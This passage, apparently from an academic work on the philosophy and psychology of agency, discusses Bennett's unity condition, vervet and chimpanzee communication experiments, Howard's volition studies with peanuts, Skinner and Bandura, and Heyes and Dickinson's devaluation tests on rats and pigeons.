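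Feedback also explains some failures of purposeful behaviour. If a machine that follows a light overshoots, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and may swing more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Because of this resemblance, they proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

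The account treats all purposeful behaviour as requiring negative feedback, but it also includes a class of purposeful behaviour that isn't corrected along the way. A frog, for example, strikes at a fly too quickly to adjust the movement by sight. The paper defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that we may *interpret* as directed at a goal, and calling the frog's strike purposeful depends mostly on that interpretation.

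If feedback is enough to give something a purpose, a thermostat has a purpose. But we can explain everything it does by describing how it responds at 66 and 70 degrees, without adding that it wants the room to be at 68.

### The unity condition

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, concludes that in such a case the intentional explanation is false and we should reject it. His *unity condition* says that a system has genuine beliefs and desires only if some class of its behaviour meets two requirements:

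- A single intentional account covers the whole class: in each case the system did what it did because it thought this was the way to get a certain kind of goal.
- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the same class.

A mechanistic generalisation, in Bennett's sense, links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable quantities. An example is "Whenever it detects this chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth". The generalisation "Whenever it has evidence that it can get food, it does what will get food" is not mechanistic. A rustle in the grass and a scent on the wind may both be evidence of a rabbit, but they have nothing else in common as stimuli, and running and digging have little in common as movements.

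The thermostat fails. Its switch responds to one quantity in one way.

A chameleon seems a better candidate for intentional explanation. It shoots out its tongue and catches a fly, apparently because it wants to eat the fly and thinks this is how to get it. Bennett expects that if we found one fairly simple mechanism controlling the whole action, with the fly's position fixing the tongue's direction, most people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop talking about what the chameleon wants and thinks. He counts this reaction as evidence that his condition fits our ordinary concepts. The robber fly's pursuit also fails the condition, because it follows a single steering rule.

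An animal might hunt by running, dodging, climbing, digging, swimming and keeping still, and find its prey by sight, smell and sound. It would be very surprising if one link between stimulus and movement produced all of this. In each hunt, the animal had evidence that some action would get it food, and took that action. Anyone who sees this pattern can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*, a prediction they could not get from a list of its separate reflexes.

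Bennett compares two people watching an animal threatened by a predator. One is a physiologist with almost perfect knowledge of the animal's brain, who predicts that it will run towards a tree and make climbing movements. Because the prediction is only approximate, the physiologist can't say whether the animal will reach the tree or hold on tightly enough to be safe. The other observer knows only that the animal wants to get away. This observer may not know whether it will climb, swim or lie still, but can predict that it will do something to improve its chances. Neither prediction is better overall, since each provides information that the other lacks.

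The unity condition is compatible with Sufficiency, because it doesn't require any behaviour to lack a physical explanation. There is a mechanism for each thing the hunting animal does to get food, but no single mechanism produces all of its food-getting behaviour. Descartes thought a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, and so could never have enough of them to act sensibly in every situation, as reason allows humans to. Bennett accepts that a reasoning animal needs a vast number of mechanisms and sees no reason why it shouldn't have them.

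A large collection of mechanisms could still be an accident. Bennett imagines Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows that have ward systems. "Joe hates cities with ward systems" is true, but it explains none of his hatreds and gives no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. Likewise, if an animal's food-getting mechanisms had come together by chance, its wanting food would not explain what it did. So Bennett adds that something must make the pattern more than a coincidence. Natural selection could do this by preserving mechanisms because they bring in food. Learning could also do it, if the animal drops methods that stop working and picks up new ones. Devaluation and omission tests on rats are designed to check roughly that.

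It isn't always clear how to count mechanisms. A fish that forecasts its own path and its prey's follows a more complicated rule than a robber fly, and Bennett never says how many adjustable quantities a single mechanism may have. He accepts that the condition is a matter of degree and that attributing thoughts to some animals will be "permissible but not very good". He also insists that whether an animal meets the condition depends on how many mechanisms there are, not on how many anyone has discovered. A naturalist could therefore reasonably credit an animal with beliefs and still be wrong.

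### An animal with one way of catching flies

Christopher Peacocke objected that, on this view, a desire to catch flies can't explain why an animal with only one way of catching them does so. The view seems too strict, since an animal with only one technique may still have thoughts.

Bennett replies that the example can be read in two ways. If a single kind of stimulus triggers the animal's single kind of movement, he doesn't think we have any strong intuition that the animal wants the fly, and he would think less of his theory if it implied that the animal did. If a wide variety of clues leads the animal to make the same movement, it looks like something that acts on what it thinks, but then it satisfies the unity condition, because the variety can all be in the inputs.

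This seems right, and human cases support it. A paralysed patient who can only blink may do so to answer a question, ask for water or greet her sister, and no single kind of stimulus sets off all those blinks. Bennett acknowledges that Peacocke's criticism led him to modify his earlier position slightly. He doesn't think variety in the movements alone could ever be enough, because an animal that always received the same stimulus would have no way to tell whether the occasion required it to run, climb or dig.

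Peacocke's objection still has some force in the case of an animal that learned its one technique by trial and error and would give it up if flies began to taste bad. Such an animal seems to be doing more than a chameleon with a fixed reflex, even if the same stimulus triggers both. Bennett thinks learning makes an intentional pattern explanatory but cannot replace the pattern, so he would have to deny that this animal wants flies, which is a real weakness of his view.

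### What a vervet wants when it calls

Vervet monkeys have three distinct alarm calls, one each for leopards, eagles and snakes, their main predators. Arnold and Bar On (2020) describe how Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth developed field methods that built on Tom Struhsaker's earlier observations of these calls. In the best-known experiments, from 1980, researchers played recorded calls when no predator was present. Monkeys on the ground tended to run into trees when they heard a leopard call, look up or take cover at an eagle call, and look down at the ground at a snake call. Snowdon notes in a review that clear evidence of such predator-specific calls has been hard to find in more than a few other species.

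These experiments are about listeners. In *Why Animals Don't Have Language*, Cheney and Seyfarth also report that vervets have at least three different-sounding calls for encounters with neighbouring groups, and that listeners treat them as roughly equivalent. So a listener seems to respond to more than the sound. But a monkey could learn of a leopard from a cry that the caller didn't intend as a message, just as people learn of a fire from smoke.

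Before asking what a caller intends, we need some reason to think that it has beliefs. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, imagines an animal that calls whenever it sees a dark patch in a clear sky. That could be a simple reflex. If the animal also gives the same call in response to dozens of other sights, smells and sounds, we would need a separate reflex to explain each one, so we should look for something that all the occasions share. It might be a faint smell that we had missed, in which case a reflex could still explain the calls. But if all they share is that each gives the animal evidence of a predator, we have some reason to say that it calls because it thinks a predator is near.

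Suppose a vervet passes this test for leopards. It might call because it wants the others to climb trees, or because it wants them to *believe* that a leopard is near. The second explanation credits the vervet with a thought about a thought, and many researchers would prefer the first because they follow Lloyd Morgan's canon, the rule of choosing the explanation that credits an animal with less. Bennett came to think that the canon was only sensible advice about what to expect, and that we should look for behaviour that fits one explanation and not the other.

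Bennett found such behaviour surprisingly hard to describe. It isn't enough if the monkey calls when the others are already in trees, because it may want them to stay there. It would help if the listeners responded in many ways, some running, some freezing and some digging, according to their circumstances. The caller would then need either a long list of wishes (that this one run if it is in the open, that one freeze if it is in the grass, and so on) or one simple wish, that they all act appropriately for a leopard being nearby. Bennett thinks this is about as close as an animal without language could get to wanting others to believe something.

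But all these responses stop the leopard from eating anyone, and the caller may want only that. Bennett therefore replaced the predator with an imaginary object, a "Quark", that the animals could eat, shelter under or use to crack coconuts. If a monkey called when it found one, and the others then used it in these unrelated ways, no single outcome would explain why it called. He doubted that any real animal meets this standard, though he found some observations of chimpanzees suggestive.

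Later experimenters used a simpler test, varying what the listeners already knew. A monkey that wants the others to climb a tree should keep calling while they are on the ground, even if they have seen the leopard, but one that wants them to know about the leopard can stop once they do. Cheney and Seyfarth tried this with captive macaques in 1990 and found that mothers called no more to offspring that were unaware of a danger than to offspring that had seen it.

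Crockford and colleagues (2012), in *Wild Chimpanzees Inform Ignorant Group Members of Danger*, placed model snakes where wild chimpanzees in Uganda would come across them. The chimpanzees were more likely to give alarm calls when some group members nearby had not seen the snake. In a 2017 follow-up, the researchers first played a recording of another chimpanzee's call. Chimpanzees that had heard an alert call gave fewer calls when they found the snake than those that had heard a resting call.

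This makes it unlikely that the calls are simply a reflex to snakes, but it is weaker evidence that chimpanzees think about what others know. A chimpanzee could have learned to call less after another has sounded the alarm, without understanding why that makes sense.

### Chimpanzees that misled a trainer

The same difficulty affects an experiment in which chimpanzees seemed to lie. Woodruff and Premack (1979) let a chimpanzee watch as someone put food in one of two containers, both out of its reach. A trainer then came in and searched whichever container the chimpanzee seemed to indicate. A trainer dressed in green handed over any food he found, while one dressed in white kept it. Heyes (2014) recounts in *Animal mindreading* that the chimpanzees learned to point to the full container for the trainer in green and the empty one for the trainer in white.

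The chimpanzees might have wanted the trainer in white to believe something false. But Heyes points out that they could have learned two simpler rules during the experiment, to point to the empty container when the trainer wore white and to the full one when the trainer wore green. Premack himself later recognised that the results did not show intentional deception. They also fail to show it under Bennett's condition, because the colour of the trainer's clothes is a single sensory cue and pointing is a single kind of movement.

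A better experiment would put the animal in a new situation where the old cue doesn't help. Povinelli and colleagues attempted this in 1990. In the training phase, one trainer watched someone hide food in one of four cups while another trainer waited outside. Both then pointed to a cup, and two chimpanzees learned to choose the one that the better-informed trainer pointed to. They might just have learned to trust whoever had been in the room, so the researchers next kept both trainers in the room and put a bag over one trainer's head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees again preferred the trainer who had been able to see. But Heyes and Povinelli found that the animals had chosen at chance in the first five trials. An animal that understood what a bag over the head does to someone's view should have done well from the start, so these chimpanzees had probably learned a new cue.

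Experiments in which chimpanzees compete for food leave similar doubts. In a study by Hare and colleagues (2001), low-ranking chimpanzees were more willing to go for hidden food when a dominant rival had not been able to see it being hidden. Heyes accepts that the low-ranking chimpanzees may have understood what the rival knew. But they may instead have learned that a rival who is visible when food is hidden usually gets it, or a rival that knew where the food was may have moved faster and scared them off. In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998), Heyes had already found alternatives of this kind for every type of evidence then available, from imitation to deception.

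A sceptic can invent a learned rule to explain almost any result, so Heyes recommends a test that could settle the question, the "goggles method". An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look different, and finds that it can see through only one of them. The experimenter then checks whether it expects others to be unable to see through the opaque pair, although it has never watched anyone else wear them. In 2019 Kano and colleagues used a similar method, with a barrier that looked the same to all the apes from a distance but was opaque for some and see-through for others. All the apes then watched a film in which an object moved while a person was behind such a barrier. Those that had found it opaque tended to look towards the place where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. Since both groups saw the same film, a rule about visible cues can't easily explain the difference.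 This is good evidence that apes can anticipate what someone with a false belief will do, though not that they ever try to give someone a false belief.

### When a signal counts as intentional

Many researchers no longer think that intentional communication requires thoughts about beliefs. That requirement came largely from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that to mean something is to intend to affect an audience by getting them to recognise that very intention. In *Exorcising Grice's ghost*, Townsend and colleagues (2017) argue that this is the wrong standard for animals and propose three requirements instead: the signaller must have a goal, it must produce voluntary signals directed at a recipient as a means to that goal, and the signals must change the recipient's behaviour in a way that helps achieve the goal.

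An animal that signals intentionally should take account of whether it has an audience, check what the audience is doing, and wait for a response. If none comes, it should persist or try something else, and it should stop once it has what it wanted. Schel and colleagues found several of these behaviours in 2013, when they showed wild chimpanzees a moving model python. Some alarm calls were more common when a friend arrived, and the callers looked back and forth between the snake and their companions and kept calling until the others were safe.

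By these criteria, a vervet that calls to get its companions up a tree is communicating intentionally, even if it has never thought about what they believe. This change is reasonable, since people also shout "Duck!" without much interest in anyone's beliefs. But some of the signs are weaker evidence of intention than they seem. An alarm clock that rings until a sleeper presses a button also persists until it gets a response and then stops, and simple feedback explains why. Feedback of this kind can less easily explain an ape that gets no response to a call and then tries a gesture, a touch and a tug on the arm, because these signals may have only their purpose in common.

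## Controlling one's own eating: agency models against linear causal models in psychology

An experimenter can ask a person, though not a vervet, to try to do something on some days and try not to do it on others, and then measure the difference. In the 1980s the psychologist George Howard and his colleagues used this method to estimate how much people control their behaviour by choice. Many of their experiments involved peanuts, which people tend to enjoy but should be able to resist.

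*Can there be an empirical science of volitional action?* (Howard and Conway, 1986) reported the first of these experiments. In *The Journal of Mind and Behavior* in 1989, Howard, Youngs and Siatczynski reported three more experiments on eating. Howard reviews the results in his chapter of *Are We Free?* (Baer, Kaufman and Baumeister, 2008), a collection of essays on psychology and free will.

The researchers divided each experiment into equal blocks of time, such as days, and randomly made each one an "eat" day or a "try not to eat" day. Random assignment meant that a participant should have been about as hungry, on average, on one kind of day as on the other. Howard took the difference in the amount eaten as a measure of volition. The researchers also varied something in the surroundings, so that they could compare the two effects:

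| Experiment | Effect of "eat" or "try not to eat" | Effect of the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Howard and Conway, first study | 0.56 | 0.13 (peanuts in or out of sight) |
| Howard and Conway, second study | 0.57 | 0.16 (written reminder or none) |
| Howard, Youngs and Siatczynski, first study | 0.53 | 0.03 (written reminder or none) |

The figures are partial eta squared values, the share of the variation in eating that a factor accounts for after the analysis has removed what the other factors explain. On average, the value for volition was about five times the value for the surroundings.

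Howard warns against making much of that ratio, since it would probably have shrunk if he had studied more outside influences. The comparison was also rather unequal, because it set an instruction to eat freely or not at all against a note and a change in where the peanuts were. If the researchers had locked the peanuts in a cupboard on half the days, the surroundings would have had a much larger effect than the instruction.

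His main claim is more modest, that volition is one cause of behaviour among others. He thinks the old debate about free will confuses whether actions have causes with whether a person's self-determination is one of those causes. Any scientist, in his view, must accept that actions have causes. He also denies having measured the force of free will. A participant who decides on a "try not to eat" day that she has earned a treat may be exercising her will, but eating the treat lowers her volition score.

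### Skinner's three links

Howard names B. F. Skinner as one of the few psychologists who believed that all human action has purely mechanistic causes. Skinner set out his linear causal model in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). One of his examples is whether someone will drink a glass of water. An experimenter can make drinking almost certain by depriving the person of water, or more likely by heating the room or putting salt in their food. These operations are the first link in a causal chain, the inner condition of thirst is the second, and drinking is the third.

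Skinner did not deny that inner conditions exist, but he thought they were "not relevant in a functional analysis". If the first link determines thirst and thirst determines drinking, we can predict the drinking from the first link alone. We also rarely have independent information about the thirst. Calling someone thirsty only because she is drinking doesn't explain why she drinks. Skinner even considered a person who refuses the water only to prove that nobody can predict his behaviour. He thought that predicting this refusal would require knowing about the person's past dealings with people like the experimenter.

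He treated self-control in the same way. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 15*, he says that people often come to control part of their own behaviour when it has both good and bad consequences. Peanuts, for example, taste good but spoil dinner. The conflict leads to a "controlling response", such as putting the jar away, which makes eating less likely. A person who does this has controlled himself just as he might control someone else. But putting the jar away is also behaviour, and Skinner explains it by the person's environment and history. In another passage quoted by the Foundation, he says these have "the ultimate control".

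Skinner's model has loops, in which the organism also controls its environment. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's page on chapter 9 of *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* quotes his remark that the experimenter's apparatus plainly controls the pigeon, but "we must not overlook the control exerted by the pigeon". The model is still linear because he traces every causal chain back to a starting point outside the organism. A critical review in The New York Review of Books quotes his reference to the "fact that all control is exerted by the environment". Experiments on thirst can show that the environment exerts some control, but the claim that it exerts all control looks more like a policy about where to stop explaining than a finding.

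### Did the instruction do it?

Critics of the peanut experiments argued, much as Skinner would have, that the experimenter controlled the eating by giving an instruction that the participant obeyed. Random assignment supports their argument, because the researchers randomly assigned the instruction, so the experiment shows that the instruction was a cause. Howard agreed that his basic design could not establish whether people were using a power of self-determination or were compelled by the instructions.

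Steven Hayes, a behaviourist, argued in 1987 that people could control themselves in these experiments because someone else knew what they were supposed to do, and that they might fail if nobody did. Howard replied with an experiment that readers could try on themselves. They would keep a jar of peanuts on their desk, toss a coin each day to decide whether to eat them, and tell a colleague the result. In a second phase, they would continue without telling anyone. If a reader ate six times as much on "eat" days as on other days in the public phase, and four times as much in the private one, the drop would measure the effect of having an audience, and most of the reader's control would have survived.

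Howard tried this on himself and found a larger difference in private, but he was the only participant and knew what he hoped to find. He also wrote that Hayes could easily produce no difference in private if Hayes wanted to. Howard may be right, but if a large difference and no difference can both be signs of volition, this experiment can't be evidence against volition.

Howard and Conway had better evidence. In their second study, participants sometimes tossed a coin to decide what kind of day it would be and sometimes chose for themselves. In both cases, the experimenter didn't know the result. The effect was just as strong when they tossed a coin, and still strong when they chose. This makes it unlikely that they were responding to pressure from the experimenter on the day, although they recorded their conditions and presumably expected someone to read the records.

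A coin toss is random, but it is also an outside signal, like an instruction. Letting people choose for themselves removes this signal, but they may choose to eat on days when they are already hungry. Hunger would then cause both the choice and the eating, and the choice itself might have no effect on whether they eat.

Howard, Youngs and Siatczynski avoided this problem. Each day, participants chose whether they would follow the coming instruction or do the opposite, and wrote down their choice. The experimenter then told them to eat or not to eat.

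| What the participant had chosen | Told to eat | Told not to eat |
|---|---|---|
| To follow the instruction | 135 g | 10 g |
| To do the opposite | 3 g | 120 g |

A hungry participant couldn't get peanuts by choosing "opposite", because she didn't yet know what the instruction would be. The instruction by itself made almost no difference, since people ate an average of 69 g over the two rows when told to eat and 65 g when told not to. The combination of choice and instruction accounted for 65% of the variance within participants. It isn't circular to say that someone ate nothing because she had chosen to do the opposite, since the choice was on paper before she ate or refused anything. By Skinner's own standard, this evidence is useful because it gives independent information about a condition between the person's history and her behaviour.

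The result makes simple obedience very implausible, but it is weaker evidence that the behaviour began with the participant. A heating and cooling system also reverses its response, since cold air switches it on in its winter setting and off in its summer setting. Like the participant, it has a stored state that determines how it responds to the signal. The participant set her own state, which the heating system did not, but the experimenter had asked her to pick one of two options. That request prompted her to choose, though not to choose "opposite". She may well have initiated the behaviour herself if that requires only that no immediate outside trigger determined which option she took. A stricter standard would also require that nothing earlier in her life determined it, and the experiment provides no evidence about that.

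Howard finally served as both experimenter and subject in a study of his own drinking, so that no other person gave the instructions. Any instructions he obeyed were his own, and he thought that volition is obeying one's own commands. This is a fair reply to the objection that the experimenter controlled the subject's behaviour, but Skinner would still have asked what led Howard to give himself those commands.

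In a related experiment on social drinking, participants tried to match daily targets of zero, one or two drinks. The targets spelled "FREE WILL" in Morse code, with one drink for a dot and two for a dash. Participants who knew about the message hit every target, while those given only the numbers improved their accuracy by up to 86% compared with a period of normal drinking. Ordinary patterns of thirst or parties would not produce that sequence, so the targets must have guided the drinking, although the researchers had supplied those targets.

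### Free will as a proportion of variance

In a chapter of Baer and colleagues' collection, William Miller and David Atencio propose estimating the effect of the will much as geneticists estimate heritability. The *volitionality* of a behaviour is the extent to which a person can control it at will. Most people can close their eyes when asked, but fewer can do a handstand or stop thinking about raccoons. Volitionality also varies between people and changes over time. Most adults can regulate their drinking, but as an addiction develops, personal choice accounts for less of it.

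Howard likewise reports that people with drinking problems showed very little control over their drinking. This is evidence against the idea that his method measures only a wish to please experimenters, since people who drink too much have no obvious reason to care less about pleasing them. He seems to have measured a real ability to make one's behaviour fit an instruction or a resolution. This ability can be short-lived. Participants with bulimia binged less often when they tried to, but Howard thought long-term control unlikely while other problems remained.

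Miller and Atencio accept that it is easier to find out whether someone can control a kind of behaviour than whether she chose it on a particular occasion. They also say that someone who acts volitionally could have done otherwise, a criterion that Haggard (2019) finds hard to accommodate in behavioural science. Howard's method offers a partial substitute, because the same person acts differently on different days with the same peanuts in front of her. That doesn't show that she could have eaten them on a day when she didn't, with her brain in exactly the state it was in. The philosopher Alfred Mele, who comments on the other chapters, points out that self-control presupposes neither that determinism is true nor that it is false, so psychologists can study self-control without settling that question.

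The proportion of variance a cause explains is also a poor measure of its strength. Suppose someone's choices account for 56% of the daily variation in her snacking when she chooses to snack every other day. If she chose to snack only one day in ten, and each choice had the same effect as before, the figure would fall to about 31%, though her self-control would be no weaker. If she resolved never to snack and kept to it, there would be no variation for her choices to explain.

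Miller and Atencio refuse to define volition as the variation left over after accounting for heredity and environment, because people often choose to do the predictable thing. Some people are also constitutionally better at resisting temptation. This position is sensible, but it means that part of the variation belongs to both volition and the other causes, so there may be no single correct figure for how much volition contributes.

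### Bandura's three-way model

Albert Bandura's social-cognitive model avoids this problem because it doesn't divide behaviour into shares. As Bandura, in *Social cognitive theory* (1999), sets it out, a person's thoughts, feelings and biology, the person's behaviour and the environment all influence one another in both directions. Applied to a man who wants to snack less, it might work like this:

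1. He expects that snacking will spoil his dinner, sets himself a limit and believes he can keep to it, so he doesn't buy peanuts. (Person to behaviour.)
2. His kitchen now has no peanuts in it. (Behaviour to environment.)
3. He wants a snack that evening, finds nothing and goes without. (Environment to behaviour.)
4. His success makes him more confident, and he sets a stricter limit. (Behaviour to person.)
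5. His friends start treating him as someone who doesn't snack, and he comes to think of himself that way. (Environment to person.)

The influences need not be equally strong, and each takes time to have its effect. Bandura relies on these delays to make the model testable, since researchers can study the influences one after another. They could not separate the causes if everything affected everything else at once.

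He also distinguishes environments by how much people can change them. Some are imposed, such as an office canteen, though people still decide how to interpret them. People choose other environments, for example by going to one café and avoiding another, and they also create some themselves. Laboratory experiments in which researchers present a stimulus and wait for a response cover only imposed environments, and are likely to make people look more passive than they are.

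In *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior*, Bandura (2007) lists four properties that make a person an agent. People form intentions, which include plans for carrying them out. They have forethought, so an imagined future can guide what they do now. They regulate themselves by comparing their actions with their own standards, and they reflect on whether their thinking and abilities are adequate.

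In his chapter of Baer and colleagues' book, Bandura recasts free will as the person's contribution to what determines behaviour, and freedom as using that influence to pursue one's goals. An action can therefore be free and still have causes. He rejects both the idea of a will that acts independently of all other causes and theories on which people merely pass on the effects of outside forces. He contrasts people with billiard balls, which can't change the shape of the table or decide whether to play.

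Skinner could answer that the man's confidence and plans have a history too. Bandura says that people partly create the conditions that form them, but he also holds that newborns have no sense of agency and acquire it by interacting with the world. The man's history therefore goes back to a time before he could have shaped anything, which seems to give Skinner his starting point outside the agent. The man's plan can still make a difference now, just as a dam can affect whether a town floods even though the flood began with rain in the hills.

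### Loops and plans in machines

Reciprocal causation counts against a one-way model but is compatible with mechanism. The robber fly and the thermostat both work by feedback loops, and both would be agents if two-way influence were enough for agency. Bandura's argument for agency must therefore depend on what the person contributes to the loop.

Bandura argues that people differ from thermostats because they create gaps between their current state and their goals as well as closing them. Someone who reaches a goal will often set a harder one. People also juggle conflicting goals, and may respond to failure by trying harder or by giving up. Thermostats do none of this, but an engineer could easily build a controller that raised its target after each success. The control theories Bandura criticises already arrange feedback loops in layers, with the upper loops setting goals for the lower ones.

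His own account of how people learn a skill also describes a feedback process. A person has a conception of how the action should go, tries it, notices where the attempt differs from the conception, and corrects the action. Miller and Atencio describe self-regulation similarly, as a seven-step cycle that begins when someone compares their present state with a standard. Both accounts outline mechanisms, on the minimal definition of a mechanism, and they mention beliefs and goals because those are among the parts.

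Bandura would dispute some of this. He holds that thoughts are brain activities, but that their workings don't reduce to the laws of lower-level processes. He compares a person to a driver, who controls the steering and brakes without knowing what happens in the engine. In the same way, people control their brain processes indirectly, by doing things that change them. The comparison is awkward because Skinner had mocked the idea of an "inner man" who drives the body like a car. Bandura denies that any such overseer exists and says that the self is the whole person. But a driver is separate from the car, while the man's decision not to buy peanuts is, on Bandura's own view, something his brain does. The analogy supports the claim that psychology needs its own level of description, but it doesn't provide a cause from outside the mechanism, and Bandura says he doesn't want one.

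An experiment could certainly favour his model over a particular mechanistic one. A fixed link from instruction to eating can't explain why people ate 120 g when told not to eat, and a model without expectations can't easily explain why people avoid temptations they haven't yet met. But a defender of mechanism can add a stored choice or a forecast to the model, which will then fit the same results. Miller and Atencio argue that ordinary learning explains how people become addicted but not how they stay sober for years, which takes a "volitional override" of strongly reinforced habits. They locate this override in the frontal cortex, so researchers could look for a mechanism there.

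Hayes and Wilson (1995), answering Bandura from the behaviourist side, argue that research can't settle many of the issues between cognitive and behavioural psychologists, because the two camps start from different philosophical assumptions about causes. That seems right about whether to call the environment the ultimate cause, but less convincing about whether a plan or a belief makes a difference. Researchers can test this by changing the plan or belief while keeping the surroundings as similar as possible. If they gave the man good reason to think that snacking would not spoil his dinner, and he started buying peanuts again, that would be evidence that his expectation had been stopping him from buying them. Skinner could correctly reply that the researchers had changed the expectation from outside, but they would still have needed to know what the man expected in order to predict how he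 would respond to the news.

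## Rats and pigeons: testing whether action rests on belief and desire

Experimenters can't change a rat's beliefs by talking to it, but they can change what it gets by pressing a lever, or how much it likes what it gets, and see whether it keeps pressing. In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that claims about animal intentions should rest on experiments of this kind. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) restates the requirement: an animal's action warrants an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it rests on an instrumental belief and a desire that combine rationally.

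An *instrumental belief* is a belief that an action will produce a certain outcome. A rat that intentionally presses a lever for sugar would have to want sugar, believe that pressing produces it, and press because of both. But the same action is consistent with many combinations of belief and desire, as Bennett's example of the tree-climbing animal showed. The experimenter therefore tries to change either the belief or the desire without changing the other.

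One simple way to write the rational combination is:

gain from pressing = [P(food if the rat presses) − P(food if it waits)] × V

Each P is the chance of food in the next moment. The difference in brackets corresponds to the rat's belief, and V, how much the rat wants the food, corresponds to its desire. If the rat presses because of this belief and desire, it should press less when either the difference or V falls, even if it does no arithmetic.

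### Spoiling the food

*Outcome devaluation* lowers V. Adams and Dickinson used it in 1981, in an experiment with three stages:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food, such as sucrose pellets. They also get another kind free, whatever they do.
2. The experimenters take the lever away. Some rats eat the food they had worked for and then receive an injection that makes them ill. Others receive the injection after eating the free food.
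3. The experimenters put the lever back, deliver no food at all, and count the presses.

The rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food.

Each stage rules out a simpler explanation. Both groups had been ill, so feeling unwell or distrusting the experimenters' food in general can't explain the difference. The lever was absent during the illness, so the rats could not have learned that pressing it makes them sick. Because no food arrived in the last stage, they could not have discovered then that pressing now produced something unpleasant.

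*Stimulus control of habits* (2023) illustrates why that last precaution matters. It reports that when no pellets arrived, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as rats without one, but they pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. A researcher who ran only the second test might have credited these rats with foresight, when they were only reacting to a pellet they disliked.

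A reflex that makes a rat press whenever it sees the lever can't explain the 1981 result, because nothing happened to weaken that reflex between the first stage and the last. The rats had to combine two things they had learned but never experienced together, that pressing led to this food and that this food was now bad.

The lever might still have put the rats off by reminding them of the sugar, even if they had no belief about what pressing did. Dickinson's group tested this in 1996 with a pole that rats could push left for one food and right for another. After the researchers devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Since the same pole was used for both foods, a reminder of the devalued one should have reduced pushing equally in both directions. This is good evidence that the rats had learned what each action produced.

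### Making the action pointless

Contingency tests change how much an action affects the chance of a reward. Suppose a rat has a one in twenty chance of getting sugar in any second when it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then starts giving it sugar, with the same one in twenty chance, in the seconds when it doesn't press. The rat still likes sugar, and pressing leads to sugar as often as before, but pressing no longer improves its chances. Psychologists call this *contingency degradation*. L. J. Hammond showed in 1980 that rats press less when this is done.

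A mechanism that only strengthened whatever the rat did just before a reward would keep it pressing, since rewards still follow presses. But rats might also press less because the free sugar fills them up or keeps them busy eating. Later experimenters therefore trained rats to perform two actions for two different foods and gave them one of the foods free. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earned the food they were now getting free, which general fullness can't explain.

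### A pigeon that pecks away its own food

An *omission schedule* goes further, because the action now cancels the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to expect food after a small visual signal and had begun to peck at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. Over the next 40 trials, this happened:

1. The pigeon pecked at the signal on every trial and got no food.
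2. Since food no longer followed the signal, the pecking died away.
3. Now that the pigeon had stopped pecking, food followed the signal again.
4. The pecking came back, and the food stopped.

The bird went through this cycle twice, and Heyes and Dickinson report that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

An association between the signal and food easily explains why the pigeon starts pecking again, because once it stops pecking, the signal is again followed by food. A belief that pecking brings food doesn't explain this relapse. It is rational for the pigeon to give up that belief when pecking keeps failing, but the food then returns on trials when it hasn't pecked. This is evidence that holding back works, so it should weaken the belief further rather than restart the pecking.

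The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff thought that an animal might keep such a belief because it still succeeds some of the time. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks had to walk away from a food bowl to reach it, because the bowl retreated when they approached. They kept approaching, but still got food about 30% of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that occasional success doesn't explain the cycle. The pigeon does notice that holding back works, since the success of holding back restores the pecking.

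The cycle counts only against the claim that the pigeon pecks in order to get the food. The pigeon may still expect food when it sees the signal. Someone could defend the claim by saying that the pigeon takes the returning food as a sign that the apparatus has been repaired and pecking is worth another try, as people sometimes reason about an unreliable car. But the pigeon would have to draw the same mistaken conclusion in every cycle, and we would have no reason to attribute that conclusion to it except to save the explanation.

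### Can anyone test a belief on its own?

Allen and Bekoff raised two broader objections. The first was that nobody can test a single belief in isolation, because an apparent refutation can always be blamed on another assumption. If a rat keeps pressing a lever for food that has made it ill, perhaps it has forgotten the illness or thinks this batch is safe. The second was that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural ecology. Levers, for example, play no part in a wild rat's life. Bekoff describes his field, cognitive ethology, as the comparative, evolutionary and ecological study of animal minds.

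Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive. They offer their criteria as practical guides, and say that an animal may fail only because the test was badly chosen. They worry more about seeing intention where there is none. People readily find purposes in sunflowers that turn to the light and mimosas that fold when touched, so researchers have to specify in advance what would make them give up an intentional explanation.

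They also argue that well-adapted behaviour is weak evidence of reasoning, because natural selection can make an animal do the sensible thing in its usual surroundings even if the animal doesn't know why it is sensible. To distinguish reasoning from this kind of adaptation, an experimenter has to create a situation in which the usual behaviour no longer works. This is a strong reply to the complaint that levers and omission schedules are unnatural, since the test partly depends on unnatural conditions. But an unnatural test can still be unfair, because an animal that can reason about one kind of action may be unable to suppress another that evolution has fixed more firmly, such as a chick's approach to food.

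Allen and Bekoff also suggested that a mental state could be about something without guiding action through a belief about means and ends. For example, a predator may have a "search image" of its prey, and a bee may have a "cognitive map". Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could show that the map is about places *for the bee*, and not just for the scientist, unless it can produce behaviour that makes sense given what it represents.

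Allen (2001) later warns, in *Intentionality*, against settling on a definition before doing the experiments. Chemists identified gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they understood its atomic structure, and defining it by those properties would have been premature. Researchers could likewise treat devaluation as a useful rough test that later work may revise. Heyes and Dickinson could accept that, provided that researchers don't revise the test just because an animal they favour has failed it.

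### The thirsty rats

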